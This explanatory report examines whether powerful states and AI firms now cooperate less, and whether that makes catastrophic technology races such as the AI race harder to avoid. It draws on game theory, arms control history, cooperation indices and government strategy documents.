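# Cooperation among powerful states and firms and its effect on avoiding technology races

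## The claim and the concepts it uses

A technology race is a contest in which rivals hurry to develop a technology because being first brings an advantage, and the hurry reduces safety. The rivals may be states, as with nuclear missiles, or companies. In artificial intelligence (AI), the United States and China compete for the lead, and so do the frontier firms, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems of their time. Restraint means developing a technology more slowly, or not at all, to limit risk. Economists, philosophers and scholars of international relations have long studied when rivals manage to exercise restraint, and much of their work concerns cooperation.

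Actors cooperate, whatever their motives, when they adjust what they do so that each is better off than if all acted alone. Two firms that adopt a common safety test because each fears a ruinous accident are cooperating out of self-interest, since each weighs only its own gains and losses. Two governments that adopt one out of concern for humanity are also cooperating, but on a cosmopolitan principle, which gives weight to people everywhere, regardless of country or company.

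A common claim about the present ties motives, cooperation and races together. It has three links:

1. The motive link: powerful states and firms once paid more heed to cosmopolitan principles, and now act more from self-interest.
2. The cooperation link: because their motives have changed, they cooperate less.
3. The restraint link: because they cooperate less, catastrophic technology races are harder to avoid.

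Versions of the restraint link are common in writing on catastrophic risk. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, an investigation for philanthropists, treats technology competition between great powers as a root driver of such risk because it pushes governments to race for military superiority, makes them paranoid about their rivals and leads them to build secretive bureaucracies. It also describes the size of these effects, and in some cases even their direction, as very uncertain. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction*, a 2023 essay on AI, describes a vicious circle in which an arms race prevents international agreements, the lack of agreements feeds paranoia, and paranoia speeds up the race. If that is right, cooperation and racing affect each other, and a decade with few agreements and a lot of racing would not by itself show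 which caused which.

### How each link can fail

The motive link fails if the earlier cosmopolitanism was weaker than people remember. States may have built institutions that helped everyone because they themselves benefited most, and scholars disagree about how far states ever act on principle. But cooperation could still have fallen for another reason, such as a new rival or a technology that is harder to inspect, and that decline could have made races harder to avoid.

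The cooperation link fails if selfish rivals can cooperate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that rivals may hold back when they share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome. They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow AI research without a government forcing them to. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the same idea to states and artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks). In their view, the United States and China can cooperate without adopting humanity's point of view, as long as each sees the race as a danger to itself.

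Good intentions do not guarantee cooperation. Suppose two governments both care about everyone on Earth, but each is convinced that the world would fare much better if it, rather than the other, controlled a decisive technology. Each then has a moral reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that a moral case for racing could take this form, though they reject it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) makes the general point that people who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, may achieve less of them than if they had not each pursued them individually.

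A government might restrain itself without any agreement, either because it thinks the technology is too dangerous to build whatever others do, or because it fears that rivals would sabotage its laboratories. Cooperation can also differ from one area to another. Two enemies can cooperate less on trade, aid and votes at the United Nations while keeping a narrow agreement on a technology they both fear. The United States and the Soviet Union made some agreements of this kind in the middle of the Cold War.

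### The payoff table

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why rivals race when they would rather not. In this example, two rivals, A and B, each choose once whether to show restraint or to race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers, from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, represent how good each outcome is for each side.

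| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the order of the numbers matters; 40, 30, 20 and 0 would work equally well. Racing alone is the best outcome, because the racer wins. Mutual restraint is second, mutual racing is third, and restraining alone is worst.

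A should race whatever B does. If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had restrained.

A game with this order of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested such a game on two colleagues in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker then came up with the story of two prisoners in separate cells. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed.

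An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. In the table, mutual racing is an equilibrium because a party that switches to restraint alone drops from 2 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either party could move from 3 to 4 by racing. A game can also have several equilibria. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather be together than at their favourite. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the theory does not determine which one they will end up in.

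The race changes in a similar way if racing alone yields less than 3. Suppose it yields 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same. If B races, A should still race, because 2 beats 0. If B restrains, A should restrain too, because restraint yields 3 and racing only 2.5. Each side's best reply is to do what the other does. This is a trust game, and it has two equilibria, mutual restraint at 3 each and mutual racing at 2 each.

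This problem is usually called the stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's that Robert Jervis made famous in political science. In Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), hunters who surround a stag will all eat well if everyone stays in place, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but one may still run because he suspects that another has not understood the plan, cannot resist a rabbit, or has similar suspicions.

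If the payoffs are treated as real amounts, though they weren't presented that way, we can calculate how much trust restraint requires. If A puts the chance that B restrains at *p*, restraint brings A 3*p* on average and racing brings 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better bet only if *p* is above 0.8. If the reward for racing alone were 1 instead of 2.5, *p* would only need to exceed 0.5. So even when both sides want mutual restraint most, a modest doubt can be enough to set off a race, and the amount of doubt it takes shrinks as the reward for racing alone approaches 3.

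In the borderline case of exactly 3, neither side gains by abandoning mutual restraint, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. But a side never does worse by racing than by showing restraint, and it does better if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer dominant in this case. That is true only of strict dominance, and a cautious government would still race.

Racing alone may bring less benefit than it seems to. One reason is that the winner's advantage, how much better it is to finish first than second, may be small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state with AGI could dominate the rest, partly because rivals could steal the system or attack the data centres that run it. Katzke and Futerman add that a state might win and then lose control of what it had built. Other entries in the table can also change, for instance if the rivals care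 about each other's people, or if racing risks a common disaster, which harms every party no matter who caused it.

In both games, mutual racing is a coordination trap, a stable outcome that no party can leave on its own and that all like less than another they could reach together. In a trust game, the parties mainly lack assurance, which verification can supply. Verification means any way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. Jervis writes that inspection helps when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, verification is not enough, because A would still do better by racing even if a perfect inspector confirmed that B was holding back. The parties need either a penalty large enough to change the payoffs or the prospect of repeated play, which lets each respond to the other's betrayal.

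Much of the disagreement about AI races is therefore about which game the rivals are playing. Defenders of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman describe a trust game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing how AI systems behave in such games, classifies races for greater capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, so the same two rivals might face both at once. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues, more fundamentally, that neither game is usually an adequate model of conflict between states, and that scholars need better models of how anyone enforces an agreement when there is no authority to do it. A two-by-two table leaves out a lot, including time and the chance to watch what the other side does, but it is still useful for showing which assumption an argument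 depends on.

### The security dilemma

The payoff table assumes that each side knows what the other wants, which is often untrue. Jervis gave the classic account of the resulting problem, the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. For example, a state that builds a navy to protect its shipping can also use it to raid its neighbours' coasts and cut off their colonies. The neighbours cannot be sure which use it intends, so they arm as well, and the first state takes their arming as proof that it was right to worry.

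In a British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints, W. G. Nicholson considered whether to build a railway from Quetta, in British India, to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, he wrote, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it would gain a considerable offensive one. If both built, the two lines would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. He concluded that building was better on balance. Nicholson had covered three of the four outcomes in the payoff table, and Jervis points out that he never mentioned the fourth, in which neither side builds.

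Leaders who do not see the dilemma make it worse. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that any nation that thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when no one pursues them. He was treating any Soviet objection as an admission of guilt. Jervis also warns of the opposite mistake, which British leaders made in the 1930s when, anxious not to provoke a needless conflict, they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

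*The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article on Jervis's essay, identifies the essay's key insight as the idea that states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war. This matters for the link between cooperation and avoiding races because a race driven at first by fear can look the same from outside as one driven by greed, so we cannot infer from a race between two powers that either has become more selfish.

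The dilemma is less severe when defence is easier than attack, and when outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition looks hard to meet for general-purpose technologies, because the same system may serve a hospital, a bank or an army. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be an exception, because they think a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and therefore easy to verify. That seems optimistic while frontier firms develop their most capable systems for general sale.

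### Races between states and races between firms

The table has the same structure whether A and B are countries or companies, and Fudenberg and Koh, who write about firms, think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But states, unlike firms, have no authority above them that can make and enforce law. Jervis starts from this point and adds that a government cannot bind its successors, even when it means what it promises. Misplaced trust can also do much more harm to a state than to a firm. In the worst case a state loses its sovereignty, while a beaten firm can sell itself to a competitor and its staff can find other jobs.

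Firms are subject to courts, which will enforce an ordinary contract between two companies. But antitrust law forbids competitors from colluding to limit output, and a joint promise to slow development could look very much like that. A government can exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law, or impose the same limit on every firm under its jurisdiction so that none loses ground to another by obeying. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who reply that such intervention might mainly protect the profits of the leading firms. Investors also influence firms, since they may abandon a company that falls behind or one whose accidents threaten their money.

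The two kinds of race are also connected. A government that could slow its own firms may not want to if it believes it is in a race itself, and firms have an incentive to encourage that belief. Harvard International Review reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned Congress that regulation would slow American companies to China's benefit.

### Which evidence bears on which link

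Evidence on the motive link comes mostly from national strategies, speeches, company charters, and polls of what citizens and officials want. Its weakness is that leaders have reasons to present self-interest as principle and, before some audiences, principle as self-interest. Indices and official acts, such as joining or leaving treaties and funding common institutions, are evidence of whether cooperation has fallen, but not of why. Experiments are more useful for studying why, because an experimenter can change what players want, or what they know about each other, and hold the rest of the game fixed.

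Formal models bear on both the cooperation link and the restraint link. They can show that selfish rivals would restrain themselves under stated assumptions, which refutes the claim that such restraint is impossible, but they cannot show that the assumptions hold. Historical cases and statistical studies of treaties and arms races test the restraint link against what states actually did. These studies face a selection problem because states tend to sign agreements they already meant to keep, so researchers may credit a treaty with restraint that would have happened anyway. The conduct of governments and firms in the AI race bears on all three links. It is the most direct evidence, but it comes from a single race that has not finished.

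## Measured cooperation among states

Whether states cooperate less than they used to depends a good deal on what one counts. *The Global Cooperation Barometer 2026* (2026) is a broad index compiled by the World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting, and the consultancy McKinsey & Company. It covers 2012 to 2024 and combines 41 metrics in five pillars. Each pillar includes both actions, which the Forum treats as direct evidence of cooperation, and outcomes, which cooperation should improve.

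| Pillar | Metrics | Some of the actions | Some of the outcomes | Change in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and capital | 10 | Goods trade, foreign investment, aid | Developing countries' share of manufacturing exports | Flat |
| Innovation and technology | 9 | Data flows, international students, cross-border patents | Internet use, battery prices | Up about 3% |
| Climate and natural capital | 8 | Climate finance, protected areas | Emissions | Up |
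| Health and wellness | 8 | Health aid, trade in health goods | Life expectancy, child mortality | Flat |
| Peace and security | 6 | Peacekeeping missions and Security Council resolutions, per conflict | War deaths, displaced people | Down |

The Forum sets the 2020 value of every metric to 1 and measures the other years against it. It inverts metrics such as war deaths, so that a rise always means improvement, and where possible it divides flows of money by world output. Within each pillar, it averages the action metrics and the outcome metrics separately, then averages the two results. The overall index is the simple average of the five pillars.

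This seemingly even-handed method produces some strange weights. Each pillar's actions make up a tenth of the index, as do its outcomes. Peacekeeping per conflict is one of three actions in the peace pillar, so it counts for one thirtieth of the index. The price of lithium-ion batteries counts for the same share, as one of three outcomes in the technology pillar. Foreign aid is one of seven actions in the trade pillar and counts for one seventieth. If peacekeeping per conflict fell by 20% from its 2020 level, the index would lose only about 0.007, and a 20% fall in battery prices would cancel the loss.

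### A steady total and weaker institutions

By this measure, overall cooperation in 2024 was about the same as in previous years, and most metrics were above their 2019 levels. The declines were concentrated in work that states do through shared institutions. By the end of 2024, peacekeeping, multilateral resolutions and health aid had each fallen by more than 20% since 2019. Total foreign aid fell by 11% in 2024 alone. Health aid sent through multilateral bodies fell by about 20% that year, compared with 3% for health aid that donors gave directly to other countries.

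The peace and security pillar declined most. Every metric in it is below its pre-pandemic level according to the Forum's summary, or "almost every" metric according to a later chapter. Peacekeeping and resolutions are measured relative to the number of conflicts, so both would fall if the number of conflicts rose and the United Nations (UN) did the same amount of work. The absolute numbers also fell. The number of people serving in multilateral peace operations dropped by more than 40% between 2015 and 2024, and the Security Council passed 46 resolutions in 2024, down from 50 in 2023.

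Technology cooperation rose, but the newer partnerships are mostly among aligned countries. The United States and China both tightened their controls on advanced technology, while the United States found partners in Europe, the Gulf and India, and China found partners in the Middle East, South-East Asia and Africa. Trade followed a similar pattern, with American imports from China falling by about 20% in the first seven months of 2025 while imports from friendlier countries in Europe and Asia increased.

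The experts the Forum surveyed in September 2025 had a much bleaker view of cooperation than its index suggested. Of 171 current and former members of its advisory councils, 85% called the world less cooperative in 2025 than in 2024. In a separate survey of 799 business executives about how changes in cooperation had affected their own companies, 57% did not think conditions had worsened.

The experts were most pessimistic about technology, where 87% saw a decline but the index shows a rise. They were least pessimistic about peace and security, where 47% saw a decline but the index shows its steepest fall. Timing explains some of this mismatch, because the index stops at 2024 and the question was about 2025. An expert who thought security cooperation had already collapsed could also reasonably answer that it had stayed the same. On technology, the experts may have been thinking more about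 export controls than the volume of internet traffic.

### General exchange and limits between rivals

Outcomes make up half the index, and the Forum concedes that factors other than cooperation influence them. For example, life expectancy can rise because a pandemic has ended. Some of the actions in the index are also doubtful measures of cooperation. Climate finance includes money that countries spend at home, so a government's spending on its own solar farms raises the score. The Forum also lacked 2024 data for several metrics. It held cross-border research spending constant and assumed that climate finance had kept growing at its average rate for 2013 to 2023, so part of the reported growth in climate cooperation is assumed.

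A larger problem for studying races is that a race can raise the index. Trade in computing equipment grew in 2024 after shrinking in 2023, and the Forum links this growth to countries' investment in AI. It estimates that companies announced about $370 billion of new foreign investment in data centres in 2025, up from about $190 billion in 2024. The technology score rises if two rival blocs each import more chips to outbuild the other, and it would fall if they agreed to buy fewer.

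The two rivals in the payoff table need a verified limit that both accept, which is much narrower than general exchange. None of the 41 metrics counts arms limits, inspections or warheads. The Forum deliberately excludes what it calls "on paper" commitments. This is sensible in an index of what states actually do, since governments break many promises, but it means that the signing or lapse of an arms treaty can't affect the index except through any wars or cyberattacks that might follow years later.

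Exchange may still help indirectly, for example if countries that trade heavily have more to lose from a rupture. But it isn't evidence that rivals have agreed to hold back. Evidence of that has to come from particular acts, and the most important of them came after the period the index covers.

### Withdrawals and aid cuts

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered his government to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. The White House's official reason, given in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), is that they "no longer serve American interests". The order followed a review, begun in February 2025, of every intergovernmental organisation and treaty the United States belonged to.

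The number of withdrawals is a limited measure of the US retreat from cooperation because the organizations and treaties involved vary in importance. The full list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the world's climate talks, as well as the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the UN System Staff College. For UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

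Few of the 66 concern weapons. One exception is the UN Register of Conventional Arms, through which governments report their trade in major weapons. Leaving it makes American arms sales slightly harder for others to track. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to bombs, is not on the list. The order is strong evidence that the United States has turned away from common institutions, but much weaker evidence about limits between rivals.

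The political scientist Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, adds the World Health Organization, the Paris Agreement on climate change, UNESCO and the UN Human Rights Council to the list of American exits. He also writes that a decade of nationalist backlash has had no discernible effect on withdrawals from international organisations in general. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is still gaining members despite its troubles. The exits are therefore largely American, although the United States matters more than any other country for a claim about powerful states.

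Other governments have continued to cooperate without the United States. The World Economic Forum points to a pandemic agreement in May 2025 and a UN convention on cybercrime that 65 states gathered to sign that October. The United States has joined neither. Kahler thinks negotiators could finish the pandemic agreement only because the Americans had left the talks. A great power's absence may make agreement easier for other states, but in a technology race those states need the great power itself to show restraint.

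The aid figures for 2025 are starker than those in the index. According to *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, aid from its 34 member donors came to $174.3 billion, 23.1% less than in 2024 after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates. This is the largest annual fall the OECD has recorded. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounts for three quarters of the drop, but 25 other donors also cut theirs. Core contributions to the UN fell by 27%, and the American contribution fell by 87.2%.

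The OECD reports that aid fell 6.1% in 2024, much less than the 11% fall the Forum reports. The figures differ partly because the Forum divides aid by national income, which was growing.

Before these cuts, aid grew by 32.7% between 2019 and 2023, as donors responded to the pandemic and then to the war in Ukraine, so even after the record cut it was only 4.2% below its 2019 level. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts that net aid will fall by a further 6.9% in 2026, to its lowest level since 2014. That would be only the second time on record that aid has fallen for three years running. The first was from 1992 to 1995, just after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow were reducing their nuclear arsenals, so aid to poor countries can evidently fall even while rivals show restraint towards each other.

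### The end of New START

The clearest case of rivals losing a checkable limit is the end of New START, a nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and gave each the right to inspect the other's sites. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) that the treaty was the last in a series of such agreements that began in 1972. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without binding caps for the first time in more than half a century.

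The treaty had been weakening for years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so the United States and Russia lost on-site verification about six years before they lost the caps. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that he could not let Americans inspect nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the caps. Foreign aid, meanwhile, rose quickly from 2019 to 2023.

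Before the treaty lapsed, Putin offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called the idea good but never accepted it. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that real arms control is now impossible without China because of its "vast and rapidly growing stockpile", the Los Angeles Times reported in *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, and Beijing has refused to join a three-way treaty. It has traditionally said that the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are far larger, must make deep cuts first.

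A cap is harder to agree on when a third country is involved. A cap on only two countries leaves the third free to catch up, so the two have a reason to refuse it. The third has a reason to refuse any cap that would keep it far behind the other two. Both positions are understandable, but together they leave all three countries without a limit.

On the day the treaty expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021. Later that month, American officials met the Russians in Geneva to discuss a wider treaty and planned a similar meeting with the Chinese, according to a Bulgarian site's summary of a Reuters report (Fakti.bg, 2026, *Reuters: US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva*). Russia made its continued observance of the old limits conditional on American conduct.

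On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting of its kind. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that nobody can win a nuclear war. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In one hint of movement, Xi's published remarks did not repeat the demand that America and Russia make cuts before China would take part.

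The three leaders also announced plans to produce more oil and joined in criticising the International Criminal Court, neither of which limits weapons.

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, was unimpressed. In the group's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he writes that no arms negotiations are under way in any format, and that five nuclear powers, including these three, have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

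Kimball, who argues for disarmament and judges the summit by that standard, also says that the major nuclear powers have made no progress on disarmament for more than 15 years and are all racing to improve their weapons. If so, much of that race took place while New START was in force, which complicates the story of decline. The treaty capped the number of deployed American and Russian weapons but did not stop either country from building better ones, and it did not apply to China. Without the cap, a race in numbers is easier to start, but the treaty's lapse alone does not show that one has begun.

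### Small groups as a substitute

The World Economic Forum interprets its own evidence more hopefully, as showing that cooperation has moved from global institutions to smaller groups of countries that share an interest in a particular problem. In September 2025, for example, 14 small and medium-sized economies, including Singapore, New Zealand and Switzerland, formed a partnership to keep trade and investment open. Laos, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore trade electricity across their borders, and the African Union has led security operations in Somalia.

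Kahler also expects middle powers, regional organisations and networks of officials, companies and charities to take on more of the work that great powers have dropped. When the United States disabled the WTO's appeals body, other members set up their own arbitration system under the same rules. A Pacific trade agreement has survived without either of the two largest economies. China has since applied to join it, which gives some support to the hope that an agreement among friendly states might eventually draw in a rival.

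Trade suits cooperation among a limited group because 14 countries that lower their barriers benefit from each other's markets even if the rest of the world stays out. But in a technology race, if A and its partners agree to hold back and B does not, B gains the advantage of being the only one racing. Climate policy has a similar weakness. In 2026 a group of countries met in Santa Marta, Colombia, and agreed on measures to speed up the move away from fossil fuels, but the three largest emitters, China, India and the United States, were absent.

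Cooperation among allies can even worsen a race with their rivals. In 2025 all 32 NATO members met the alliance's target of spending 2% of national output on defence, which more than ten had missed the year before. They have now set a target of 5% for 2035. The allies are cooperating successfully, but Russia sees a large military build-up, whatever its purpose, and the security dilemma suggests that Russia will respond with one of its own.

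Small groups can still restrain races if the rivals themselves belong. New START had only two members, the United States and Russia. Outsiders can host talks and suggest terms, and they might supply inspectors whom neither rival regards as an enemy, but the rivals have to accept the limit. In 2025, Armenia and Azerbaijan agreed on the text of a peace treaty with help from the European Union and the United States, and Türkiye mediated between Ethiopia and Somalia.

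A group of friendly states might slow a rival by denying it something it needs, such as advanced chips. Such controls force restraint on the rival but leave the countries that impose them free to race. They also give the rival a strong reason to develop its own supply. Companies also evade such controls. When China restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for many electronic products, Chinese companies quickly found ways around the rules, according to Kahler.

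Allies also have limited influence over the great power that protects them. Kahler observes that countries such as Australia, Canada and Japan have found it hard to depart from the US position on China while they rely on American protection. He concludes that the major powers remain "indispensable" for nuclear arms control.

He allows that those powers could cooperate where they fear the same outcome, such as nuclear war or the risks of AI. He argues that avoiding a common disaster takes less elaborate institutions than many other kinds of cooperation. He expects military consultations and rules for managing crises on nuclear weapons, rather than new treaties. The dialogue promised in Shenzhen five months later fits that forecast. The dialogue may make an accidental war less likely, but it sets no limits for the three countries and gives them no way to check on one another.

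## What states say and want

The American withdrawals and aid cuts show that conduct has changed, but they are weaker evidence about motives. A government may keep a treaty for decades out of self-interest, or leave one on principle because others cheat. In 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty, under which it and Russia had given up ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Washington said that Russia had been violating the treaty for years, and its NATO allies agreed. But the treaty also left China free to build such missiles, so leaving it served an American military interest as well, and nobody could tell from the withdrawal alone which reason mattered more.

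The prisoner's dilemma table at the start of the report shows the difficulty precisely. Suppose the payoffs measure the benefit to each country's people, and government A cares about B's people half as much as its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 4.5 to A (its own 3 plus half of B's 3) and racing alone is worth 4, so A holds back if it expects B to hold back. If A expects B to race, restraint is worth 2 and racing is worth 3, so A races. A purely selfish government in a trust game makes the same choices. We could therefore infer from either government's choices what it expected its rival to do, but very little about whether it cared about the rival's people.

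Better evidence comes from cases where principle and interest conflict, and from the reasons governments give when they have to justify themselves. Such reasons are easy to give, but they at least show what a government thinks it needs to defend.

### Three American strategies

American presidents periodically publish a national security strategy. The Obama administration's *National Security Strategy* (2015) listed four enduring national interests: the security of the United States and its allies, a strong economy in an open world market, respect for universal values "at home and around the world," and an international order based on rules.

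The document is hard to classify because the administration counted universal values, which look cosmopolitan, as American interests. It put climate change and severe disease outbreaks among the top risks to those interests, alongside an attack on the homeland. It also argued that the United States is safer when fewer people are destitute, which is a reason to help poor foreigners even without caring about them.

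The Biden administration kept much of this in its *National Security Strategy* (2022). It based the strategy on Americans' security, prosperity and democratic values, and placed climate change, hunger and disease at the core of national security. But it devoted much more space to rivalry. It described China as the only competitor with both the intent to reshape the international order and, increasingly, the power to do it. The administration planned to outcompete China and to protect America's technological lead with export controls and investment screening. It also offered to work with any willing country, including rivals, on shared problems such as arms control.

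The second Trump administration broke with this approach in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025). The document's "sole focus" is protecting core national interests, and the administration considered other countries' affairs relevant only if they directly threatened those interests. It accused earlier strategists of defining the national interest so broadly that almost nothing fell outside it. It also rejected what it called the ideology of climate change and proposed replacing aid to Africa with trade and investment.

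Even so, the administration shows some concern for the rest of the world in the document. It claimed credit for peace deals in eight conflicts and counted saved lives among the benefits, though its main argument was that distant wars are bad for America. It also defended national self-interest by writing that the world works best when nations put their own interests first. That is true in some situations, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

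All three administrations based their policy on the national interest but differed over how much it includes. In 2025 the Trump administration therefore defined that interest much more narrowly, rather than switching from principle to self-interest. Technology policy changed less. The administration wants American technology and standards, especially in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to "drive the world forward", and it calls economic and technological preeminence the surest long-term way to prevent a major war, a belief that would give a government little reason to slow down.

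American policy has alternated with elections, so the change was not a steady decline. Esther Brimmer of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, notes that Trump's 2025 speech at the UN returned to the themes of sovereignty and independence from his four first-term speeches. Biden's strategy came in between. This alternation may trouble a rival as much as a decline would, because no president can bind the next.

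### China's language of common goods

Chinese leaders now speak more readily about humanity as a whole than American leaders do. Xi Jinping has promoted a "community with a shared future for mankind" for more than a decade. In September 2025 he proposed a Global Governance Initiative with five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, putting people first, and practical results.

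The order of that list matters because sovereign equality protects governments rather than people, and shields them from foreign criticism of how they treat their own citizens. The Trump administration also defends sovereignty and says it will not impose democracy on others, so the two rivals have moved closer on this point. That could make a narrow agreement easier, since neither side would ask the other to change its political system. It could also make verification harder, since inspection means letting foreigners examine what happens inside the country.

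### Half a century of UN speeches

Every September, each government gets about 15 minutes at the UN General Assembly to raise whatever it thinks most important. For *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data*, Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017) collected more than 7,300 of these speeches from 1970 to 2014 so that researchers could use them to estimate governments' positions.

In *Legitimacy challenges to the liberal world order*, Kentikelenis and Voeten (2020) used a later version of the collection that runs to 2018. They extracted statements about the world economic order and its main institutions: the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the trading system. They sorted these into threats to leave, criticisms or calls for reform, neutral reports of cooperation, and endorsements.

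Governments' criticism of common institutions fell, which suggests they were not turning against them. Most criticism of the World Bank and the IMF came between 1975 and 2000, and most criticism of the trading system came between 1990 and 2005. Criticism jumped briefly around the 2008 financial crisis. After 2016 it rose very slightly, while statements of support or cooperation rose more. Threats to leave were rare throughout.

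Criticism of the economic order can fall without support for it rising. In the last decade of the data, fewer than half of the speeches mentioned the economic order. Kentikelenis and Voeten suggest that poor countries may have stopped complaining because they gain more from globalisation than they used to, or because they think nobody listens. To check whether the speeches are informative, Kentikelenis and Voeten compared leaders' remarks on debt relief with what the same countries' officials said at IMF and World Bank meetings. The positions largely matched, although officials used less emotional language. So the speeches are informative about what governments want, but not about why they want it.

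Governments also use the debate to present themselves. In *Dynamics of salient normative status dimensions and issues in a changing international order*, Hecht (2025) read and coded 3,142 speeches from 17 years between 1978 and 2023, counting how often governments claimed to be democratic, protect human rights, empower women, protect the environment, develop their economies or fight poverty. In 2018, for example, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told the Assembly that China had lifted more than 700 million people out of absolute poverty in 40 years.

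Hecht found that governments had claimed new values without dropping old ones. She accepts that some of the claims are insincere, but argues that even these show what a government thinks others admire. But most of the values concern how a state treats its own citizens, and a government can become prouder of its schools and elections without caring more about foreigners.

Both studies are also limited as evidence about powerful states. The United States gives only one of nearly 200 speeches each year, so an American turn towards self-interest would barely change the totals. The speakers have changed too. National leaders once left most of the speeches to ministers and diplomats, but since 2014 they have given more than half, and politicians are more likely to promote their own agendas.

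In 2025 many leaders still defended common rules. The United Nations' *Rules-Based Order ‘Best Defence’ against Law of Strongest, Leaders Stress*, an account of the debate's second day, quotes Switzerland's president, who called multilateralism and the UN essential for peace and prosperity. But small countries gain a good deal from rules that bind large ones, so Switzerland might well have said the same purely out of self-interest.

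### Was the old order a fiction?

Canada's prime minister doubts that powerful states were less selfish in the past. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) told the World Economic Forum's annual meeting that countries like Canada had always known that the story of a rules-based order was "partially false". He said the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them and enforced trade rules unevenly, and that how strictly international law applied depended on who was accused and who was the victim.

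Carney borrowed an image from Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who later became president. A greengrocer under communism puts a party slogan in his shop window to stay out of trouble, although neither he nor anyone else believes it. Carney said Canada had put up a similar sign, and he urged other countries and companies to take theirs down.

Carney also called the fiction useful, because American dominance helped provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system, collective security and ways to settle disputes. On this account, other countries received common goods from a power pursuing its own interests, which is a serious problem for the motive link. Carney still thinks something important has broken. Great powers now use tariffs, finance and supply chains to coerce others, and he warns that their allies will respond by becoming less dependent on them.

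Carney was arguing that middle powers should band together, and that argument is stronger if the old order is beyond repair. A reply published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, rejects his analogy on the grounds that the smaller countries believed in the rules, unlike the shopkeepers with their communist slogans. The reply grants that great powers used the rules to exercise power, but questions whether small countries would have preferred another method.

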